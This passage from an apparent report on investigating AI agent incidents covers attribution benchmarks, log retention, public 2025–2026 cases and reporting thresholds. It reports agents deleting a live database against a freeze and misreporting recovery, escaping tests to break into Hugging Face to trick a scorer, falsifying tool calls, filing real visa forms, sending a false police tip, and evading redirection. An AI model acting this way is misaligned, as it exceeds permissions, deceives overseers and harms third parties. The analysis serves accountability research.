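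Larger models aren't reliably better at tracing failures. In one case in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the short runs than a version a third of its size. Reading more of the log doesn't always help either. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) selected the steps linked to the final result and shortened the rest. Their method was slightly more accurate than the best rival in each of their main tests while processing 66% to 90% less text. Their tests included a set of failures averaging 156 steps. On Who&When, however, they gave the model the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator of a real incident may not have.

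#### Inserted errors and natural ones

Attribution methods' scores depend heavily on how the correct answers were obtained. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, producing 12,326 failures with known causes. Two methods that learn from labelled examples do very well on such failures. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal signals as it reads each step, while *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only patterns of words and characters. Both do much worse on TraceElephant, a set of failures that occurred naturally.

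| Method | Test set | Origin of the failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | Natural, with labels from experts | 52.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, short and long runs | Natural, with labels from experts | 45.4% and 33.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro | Inserted errors | 91.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro | Inserted errors | 90.9% |
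| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 runs | Inserted errors | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | TraceElephant, two agent systems | Natural | 35.7% and 27.0% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% |

The method of Duan and colleagues ranks steps by their wording and cannot reason about cause and effect, yet it finds nine in ten inserted errors. This suggests that inserted errors probably differ in wording from the steps around them, and a high score may partly reflect how well a method detects that difference. The test sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the runs and the number of examples to learn from, so insertion may not explain the whole gap between the scores for inserted and natural failures. The figures for natural failures are the better guide to real incidents.

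*AgenTracer* describes a way to label failures automatically by inserting faults and replaying runs, which can produce many more labels than experts could. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* argues that regenerating a whole run can also change the part before the error.

#### Labels that may be wrong

Naagarajan and Streif found that much of the reported accuracy may come from the labels often marking the last step. On some test sets, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. Replay could confirm a decisive step, meaning one after which the goal was out of reach, in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing, and the label marked the step where it stopped. On the 66 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

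Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Several published systems still have a clear advantage by this measure. Canale and Soulis also found that the shortcut fails when a diagnosis is used to guide an intervention. Forcing one model to intervene at the last step cut its score by 17.1 points.

A failure may also have no single correct attribution. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every faulty step in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. The researchers conclude that models seem bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they asked models several times and compared the answers with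 all three experts' views, the models did much better.

This explanation fits the high scores on inserted errors, which have a known answer. But accepting several answers also makes it easier to be right by luck, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better diagnosis. The advice of In and colleagues seems sound either way. They rank steps by the share of experts who marked them, so engineers can start with the steps that every expert marked and treat the others as matters of judgement.

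#### What this would mean for the invoice case

Even a perfect program of this kind would only partly explain the theft. Jin and colleagues, for instance, consider only the model's actions as possible causes. In the invoice case, such a program would identify the agent's decision to pay, or perhaps an earlier step in which it accepted the false payee. It could not identify the missing payment limit or the active login, because neither is a step in the log. Companies that relied on these programs would blame the model for nearly every incident and could overlook controls that would be cheaper to fix.

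Software may more easily answer the broader question of whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that does this for failed programming tasks. The best version, which could run code and tests in an isolated environment, agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between humans. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. A similar system could perhaps sort incidents into failures of the model, the scaffolding and the permissions, but it would need records of the permissions.

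### Keeping and combining the evidence

The evidence may be gone by the time anyone looks for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If the firm in the invoice case discovers the theft when it checks its accounts at the end of the quarter, the developer may no longer have its copy of the logs.

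Incidents may be discovered late because automatic monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could do more damage, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, which would include an accounts agent.

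Storing logs for longer increases the privacy risk. The invoice agent's logs would contain suppliers' bank details and employees' messages, and someone might still identify the people involved even if codes replaced their names. Removing sensitive text can also remove evidence. A clerk who blanks out the body of the email to protect a supplier would also delete the hidden instructions. It would be safer to give an investigator supervised access to the full log and publish only a shortened version.

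Replay also requires the same version of the model in the same environment. If the developer has retired that version, investigators can test only its successor, and a newer model that ignores the email does not show why the old one followed it. Even when the version is still available, a customer who accesses it over the internet may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, and would then have to compare how often the harm recurs. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers set up secure access for investigators of severe incidents. This access would be more useful if it included retired versions.

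The remaining records are split between companies. The firm and the developer each have some of the information, a software supplier may hold the scaffolding's logs, and the firm's bank has the payee's details. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. Unless the records share identifiers, someone has to match each payment to a model response by time alone, which is difficult if the agent handles hundreds of invoices a day.

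Companies may also be unwilling to hand over records. Developers have little incentive to publish some of their findings, and Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage everyone from documenting an incident fully. A deployer can rely less on the others if, with every payment, it saves the complete model input, the model version, and the permissions and logins active at the time.

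## How causes were assigned in public cases of 2025 and 2026

Companies hold most of these records, so the fullest public account of an incident tends to come from a company involved. That company knows the most about the event, but it also has products to sell and perhaps lawsuits to avoid. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 can be partly checked because someone outside the company also described what happened.

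### Two coding agents with access to live systems

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. Lemkin reported the incident on X, with screenshots. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and wrongly told him that he could not get the data back. The word "panicked" is weak evidence of a cause, as is an agent's written reasoning.

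Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He did not blame Lemkin, and said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode for planning without touching the code. These remedies imply that the platform had let the agent reach live data during development, and that Lemkin's freeze was only a text instruction, which the model could fail to follow. Masad did not explain in his reply why the model failed to follow it.

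Amazon attributed a December 2025 outage at its cloud division, AWS, to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". The Financial Times had reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without oversight and that the agent chose to delete and recreate a system that customers used, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon said it affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false".

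Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or without one. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that no person did. Both points are right. Amazon's argument helps in deciding what to fix, because it shows that such outages can happen without AI, but it doesn't show that the agent's decision played no part in this one. The outage may have required both the excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete.

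An Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. However, the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and Amazon didn't require a second person to review the changes until after the incidents. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon's leaders had also set a goal that 80% of developers use the tool each week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Nobody has shown that this goal contributed to the outage, but an investigator would want to ask whether it did. Amazon never published its internal report on the cause.

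### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model had caused it. OpenAI then announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents had escaped from the test environment.

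Making the connection required records from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained impossible tasks, the models persisted over long periods, and messages between agents drew them away from their original goal. OpenAI also describes security failures, including previously unknown flaws in the software that supplied packages to the agents.

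The same report contains much of the evidence for a different emphasis. Agents started leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cyber test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the package software. They shut it down and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response.

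Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with the missed warnings, while the security company Recorded Future titled its account *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. These accounts mostly agree on the facts but emphasize different causes in the same chain, and each cause suggests a different remedy: training the model differently, containing it better, or giving someone clear authority to stop a test.

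OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its findings. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

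Their account differs from OpenAI's on motive. OpenAI writes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that many were already confident that their task was impossible. They also report that the instructions clearly limited agents to one intended method, and that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the task. Hiding the answers better might help if the agents were looking for answers, but it would do little to stop them from trying to trick the scorer.

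### Anthropic's changing explanations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first explanation was that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

In September Anthropic put more weight on the model as a cause. Its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic concluded that the models' actions were misaligned, although limited to the exercises they had been given. The harm still required the open connection, but the experiment weakened the explanation that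 the model had mistaken the real world for a simulation. A cause recorded in July would have needed revision six weeks later.

An account can also give both human choices and model behaviour as causes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the evaluation firm's engineers left internet access on and chose a fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain without being told to. The firm's choices made the mistake possible, but the models' behaviour also mattered, since it differed between runs.

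In October, Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper's four categories all describe something Claude did: it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data, or evaded the limits of one of its own tools. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations and gave less detail than usual, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. This is a good reason to withhold detail, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

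News reports supplied some of the missing details. In May and August, agents filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's live website. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that they did so after practice environments failed to load. None of the applications had been processed when reviewers found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

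Anthropic described the cases as having minimal real-world impact. The White House responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Unlike Anthropic, the police were judging the supervision as well as the damage.

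### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

The clearest two-sided case involves Trajectory Labs, a small organisation that tests AI agents for misbehaviour, and Epoch AI, a small research group that publishes data and benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in a Trajectory test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff in October 2026, but accessed no private data. Both organisations published reports on the incident.

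*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case in which Trajectory gave its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the live site twice. Trajectory also disclosed that there was a gap in its oversight after a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it actively while it runs and report fully afterwards.

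Epoch could tell from its own records what had reached its website, but only Trajectory knew what it had told the agents and who was meant to be watching them. An incident record based only on Epoch's evidence might describe a hostile agent without mentioning that the agents had been ordered never to stop.

Neely argues that each organisation was more candid because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, though he also notes that both had reputational reasons to be open. This pressure depends on a victim that notices the intrusion, can identify the source and is free to publish. A small business that received a few strange requests might never learn where they came from.

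### The stated causes compared

| Who gave the account | Model | Instructions | Tools and environment | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's chief executive | Asserts that the agent deleted the data; leaves out why it ignored the freeze | Leaves out the freeze as a cause, but promises a planning mode | Asserts that the agent could reach live data and lacked the right documents | Leaves out whether anyone had to approve a deletion |
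| Amazon | Denies that AI was the cause | Leaves out what the engineers asked Kiro to do | Asserts that a role was misconfigured | Asserts "user error"; mentions peer review only as a later safeguard |
| OpenAI | Asserts persistence and a tendency to cheat on tests | Asserts that some tasks were impossible | Asserts software flaws and reduced safeguards | Reports early alerts; leaves part of its response process to a separate review |
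| Anthropic, October | Asserts four kinds of unintended action | Withholds some detail about each case | Asserts that Claude evaded restrictions; news reports add the failed practice environments | Asserts that it found the cases itself; the police criticised the delay |
| Trajectory Labs, as Neely summarises it | Asserts that agents returned to the live site after redirection | Asserts an impossible task and an order never to give up | Asserts that a local copy failed to hold the agents | Asserts a gap during a manager's absence |

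A company's remedy is often better evidence of an incident's cause than its explanation. Amazon attributed its outage to a user, then required peer review for everyone with access to live systems, which suggests it saw a weakness in its own procedures as well. Anthropic described what Claude did, then restricted some of its models' internet access during tests. The inference isn't certain, since a careful company also fixes weaknesses unrelated to the incident. But if records listed remedies beside stated causes, readers could notice when the two don't match.

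Comparing the cases also casts doubt on OpenAI's word "rare". OpenAI and Trajectory both describe an agent that could not complete its task as intended, and Anthropic's agents were in a similar position because their practice environments had failed. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in OpenAI's test were impossible. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had tried to break into three public data providers after ordinary ways of getting statistics failed. They traced two of the attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. None of these agents had a cybersecurity task.

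It seems common for agents that can't finish a task to look for a way around the rules, though OpenAI may be right that its exact combination of circumstances was unusual. Each company can treat an impossible task as a defect in one test, and only someone who reads several accounts together will see that such tasks recur.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although automation had left crews with little practice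 for the emergency they suddenly faced.

Her idea is that blame falls on the nearest human, even though that human had little real control. The first part fits the AWS outage, since Amazon blamed a "user" in its statement and cleared the AI product it sells. The second part is doubtful, because the engineers reportedly let the agent work without intervening, and a default setting would have made it ask first. They seem to have had more control than a pilot with seconds to react.

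This is the best reply to Elish's argument as applied to AI agents. Operators and deployers choose an agent's permissions and supervision, and they would have less reason to limit its access if nobody blamed them for giving it unlimited access. But the reply is a stronger argument for holding the deployer responsible than for blaming an individual operator. Amazon does not say whether the engineer who ran Kiro had also misconfigured the role, and an engineer usually can't decide whether a company requires peer review.

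The other four cases fit the idea less well. Masad blamed neither Lemkin nor an employee. Anthropic put the model first in its October categories, and OpenAI focused its explanation on the models and the test. OpenAI's on-call staff could easily have become scapegoats for not stopping the test in June, but OpenAI did not single them out in its report. Trajectory's absent manager could have become one too, although it is more useful to ask why nobody covered for that person.

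Some of these accounts carry the opposite risk of protecting the organisation by blaming the agent. A headline about a "rogue" agent makes an incident sound like an escape nobody could have expected, even if staff had seen warnings. Both errors blame whatever acted last, whether a person or a program, and miss the earlier decisions that led to the failure.

The operator in the invoice case would be an obvious person to blame. The firm could truthfully report that an employee had left a login active, discipline the employee and close the case. But the payment tool would still have no limit, so the next hostile email might succeed. A fairer account would describe what each person knew, what they had the authority to change and how much time they had.

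In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly.

The five cases look consistent with this. Lemkin had a large audience and got a public reply from a chief executive. The visa forms involved the federal government and drew a response from the White House. But these cases are well known partly because someone responded, so they can't show how often companies ignore less prominent victims. The database used by Richards and colleagues has a similar bias.

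### What companies leave out of their own accounts

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts about their own incidents. OpenAI disclosed missed alerts and Trajectory disclosed a gap in oversight, which outsiders would have found very hard to discover. Bias in such reports is easier to see in their emphasis, timing and scope than in false statements.

Several companies describe the cause in a way that avoids blaming the product they sell. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed access settings. OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards in its public products, and Anthropic wrote in September that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. These statements may well be true. OpenAI tested its claim and found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, but the reader has to trust the company's choice of test. Masad,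 by contrast, criticised Replit's own product in his reply, perhaps because a customer had already published the screenshots.

Early accounts are also less complete. OpenAI's first disclosure did not say when its staff had noticed the suspicious activity. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, OpenAI objected to "several inaccuracies" in a timeline published by Reuters but did not identify them. According to the August report, staff noticed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Victims revise their accounts too. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected the length of the attack to four and a half days overall and two and a half inside its own systems. A database should therefore record the date of each account and keep earlier versions.

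A company also can't report what it did not notice. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that AI developers may lack the monitoring to catch their own models doing harm. The timeline in OpenAI's report on Hugging Face begins in May, but Cable and colleagues found similar agent activity from at least 6 March, only some of which they link to OpenAI. In September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, described about 18,000 posts by agents on a small German wiki. Collusion.wiki believes that OpenAI had discovered this activity and said nothing, but also that these were probably different agents from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, leaving them out of a report on that incident would not in itself be misleading, but it would still make the incident look more isolated than it was.

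Public databases have these limits too. The AI Incident Database's list of AI systems allegedly implicated in the Hugging Face case includes OpenAI's models, OpenAI's testing infrastructure and Hugging Face's production systems. A count of "implicated systems" would therefore include the victim's systems as well as the attacker's.

### What independent investigators would add

The work of Wijk and colleagues shows that outside investigators are valuable, and that their value depends heavily on the terms they work under. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted. They established the agents' motives in more detail than OpenAI's report does. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples they found were small tests, but future investigators can't assume that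 an agent's log is accurate.

OpenAI limited what the outside team could investigate. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July, and that most of the missed warnings came earlier. The team could therefore say a lot about the model but little about how it was supervised. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

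Some of the limits were practical. The team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. Its members could not read millions of words themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They admit this model made errors, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and might have misled them. Their second and third visits substantially changed the report, so it would have been worse if the investigation had lasted only two days, as originally planned.

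Investigators without inside access can work quickly but often can't reach a firm answer. Cable and colleagues found no sign that the break-in attempts they identified had succeeded, but warned that their records were incomplete. Eight days later, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) reported in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents in the same wave of activity had got into staging environments, the test versions of websites. These investigators had worked for 48 hours using only public data. Because some records had been erased or were inaccessible, they could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

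A company shouldn't choose the questions in an investigation of its own incident, because its decisions may be what most needs outside scrutiny. There are still reasonable objections to giving outsiders more power. Companies understand their own systems better, logs contain private data, and a full report could teach criminals how to repeat an attack. These are good reasons to restrict what investigators publish, and perhaps to start with the company's own account.

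For a serious incident, investigators should set the scope themselves, obtain records from the victim as well as the developer, and interview the staff who handled the warnings. The company could correct errors and ask them to withhold dangerous details, but someone else should settle disputes over redactions. Most incidents are too small for this, and paired accounts like those of Trajectory and Epoch would be much cheaper. The firm in the invoice case could at least ask its model's developer for a separate written account of what it thinks went wrong.

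## Reporting thresholds and what they hide

Other organisations can learn from an incident only if someone records and reports it, and most rules exempt incidents below a certain size. Banks measure size in money, while AI laws mostly use kinds of harm, such as a death or a breakdown of critical infrastructure. Both approaches save work, but the reported incidents are not a representative sample of all incidents. Analysts can partly correct for a money threshold, but they have no comparable method for a threshold based on kinds of harm.

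### Money thresholds in the invoice case

The Basel Committee sets the minimum reporting threshold at €20,000 per loss event. National supervisors may raise it to €100,000 for banks above a certain size, but only when calculating the average annual losses that affect capital. According to ORX, Canada uses 30,000 Canadian dollars and Switzerland 25,000 francs, while a 2024 US proposal would have had banks describe losses above $20,000. Consortia choose their own thresholds. ORX's members submit losses from €20,000, and the Italian consortium DIPO has used €5,000.

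A bank compares the threshold with the net total of an event. It adds up the losses that entered its accounts during the past ten years and subtracts any recoveries it received in the same period. An event that costs €16,000 one year and €7,000 the next therefore counts, because the total is €23,000. The result for the invoice case depends on whether the firm groups the payments and when it gets money back:

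| How the firm records the case | Amounts | At €20,000 | At €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three payments, before recovery | €30,000, €18,000 and €12,000 | Only the first counts | None counts |
| Three payments, after recovering €25,000 of the first | €5,000, €18,000 and €12,000 | None counts | None counts |
| One event, before recovery | €60,000 | Counts | Does not count |
| One event, after recovery | €35,000 | Counts | Does not count |

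The Basel grouping rule requires the last two rows. Without it, a firm that had lost €35,000 could have nothing to record.

Applying the threshold to the net loss can hide incidents from anyone studying agents. If the firm had recovered €45,000 instead of €25,000, its net loss would have been €15,000 and the theft would have been left out of the data. A threshold on the gross loss would have kept it in.

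The higher threshold can also hide a large total. If each of the forty-one firms that received the email lost €60,000, the losses would total €2.46 million, but no single loss would reach €100,000.

### How a threshold distorts the figures

Suppose a firm has 1,000 losses a year, none smaller than €1,000, and the share of them above any amount *x* is €1,000/*x*. It would report 50 losses at a threshold of €20,000 and 10 at €100,000. The median of all the losses is €2,000, but the median reported loss is €40,000 at the lower threshold and €200,000 at the higher one. A country that raised its threshold would seem to have fewer and much larger losses, even if its firms' actual losses had not changed.

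Statisticians call such data truncated, and they have a standard correction. Let *u* be the threshold, F(*x*) the share of all losses that are no larger than *x*, and f(*x*) the density, which describes how common losses near *x* are. An analyst who sees only losses above *u* should replace f(*x*) with

f(*x*) / (1 − F(*u*))

This is the density of a loss given that it was large enough to report. The analyst multiplies these values for all the reported losses to get the likelihood, then chooses the curve that makes it as high as possible. To estimate the number of events of every size, the analyst multiplies the number of reports by

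1 / (1 − F(*u*))

In the example, 1 − F(€20,000) is 0.05, so the correction multiplies the 50 reports by 20 and gives an estimate of 1,000 events. At €100,000, it multiplies the 10 reports by 100 and gives the same estimate. The second estimate is less reliable because the correction also multiplies the chance variation in the number of reports. That variation is typically about 7 reports when the average is 50 and about 3 when it is 10, so the estimated total varies by about 140 events at the lower threshold and 320 at the higher one.

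#### Ignoring the threshold

An analyst who leaves out the correction treats the missing small losses as if they had never happened. The table shows how many losses above €1 million the analyst would then expect each year, given plenty of data from the example. In a lognormal curve, which is a common choice for losses, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve.

| Method | Expected losses above €1 million a year |
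|---|---|
| Correct for the threshold, using the right family of curves | 1 |
| Ignore the threshold and fit a curve of the form (€1,000/*x*)ᵃ to the 50 reports | About 9 |
| Ignore the threshold and fit a lognormal curve to the 50 reports | About 0.09, or one every eleven years |
| Fit the same lognormal curve, but apply it to all 1,000 events | About 1.8 |

In the second row, small losses are missing, so large ones seem typical and the analyst expects too many of them. In the third, the reported losses look less spread out than the full set, so extreme losses seem very unlikely. Part of that error comes from using the wrong family of curves. In the last row, the analyst knows how many events there were but assumes they all resemble the reported ones.

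Ignoring the threshold can lead a bank to hold too little capital or too much. Chernobai, Menn, Rachev and Trück (2005), in *Estimation of Operational Value-at-Risk in the Presence of Minimum Collection Thresholds*, used public loss data and found that it led to too little. Baud, Frachot and Roncalli (2002), in *How to Avoid Over-estimating Capital Charge for Operational Risk?*, warned that it can lead to too much. The direction of the error depends on the curve and on how the analyst estimates the number of events, so a bank can't assume that ignoring the threshold is cautious.

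#### Why the correction needs an assumption

The correction uses F(*u*), the share of losses below the threshold, and the reports contain no losses from that range. The analyst has to assume that the curve continues downwards in a particular way. Suppose the formula for the curve is known, but the size of the smallest loss is not. The same 50 reports then fit very different totals:

| Smallest loss | Share of losses above €20,000 | Estimated events a year |
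|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | 25% | 200 |
| €1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| €100 | 0.5% | 10,000 |

All three versions predict exactly the same pattern above €20,000, so more reports of large losses would not help to choose between them.

The assumption is especially doubtful for AI agents because small and large losses may have different causes. An accounts agent's small losses might come mostly from misread invoices and its large ones from thefts. Extending a curve fitted to the thefts would not show how often the agent misreads invoices. The firm would have to count the small errors, at least for a while or in a random sample.

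### Legal triggers for AI incidents

Four sets of rules matter most for companies that build advanced AI. The first applies to "high-risk" systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. The other three apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Has little to apply to before December 2027 |
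| EU AI Act, Article 55, with a voluntary code | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

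#### The European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can cause the harm indirectly. The European Commission's draft guidance, as described by the law firm Latham & Watkins, includes the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a doctor acts on it.

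Amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not postpone Article 73, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has almost no practical effect until those rules start. Hennis (2026) points out in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that a deployer's duty to inform the provider of a serious incident also starts later.

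Under the amendments, a company that develops both a high-risk system and the model it is built on will generally report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the information on.

The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) turns the vague "without undue delay" into a commitment to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the code's deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

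#### California and New York

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

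An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. A later analysis for the California Legislature shows that this was partly deliberate, since amendments narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm.

New York adopted California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have used its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its environment has clearly met the states' shared definition.

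The invoice case would almost certainly trigger none of these rules. Nobody was hurt, an accounts agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, and €60,000 is far below $1 billion. Counting all forty-one firms together would not change that under the state laws, because they have no category for many small thefts.

### The Hugging Face incident under California and EU rules

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they caused no known deaths or injuries, which left only California's deception category. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions:

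- **Deception against the developer.** This was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to produce the behaviour.** This was probably met. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software, but it had not designed the test to make them deceive anyone or attack a real company.
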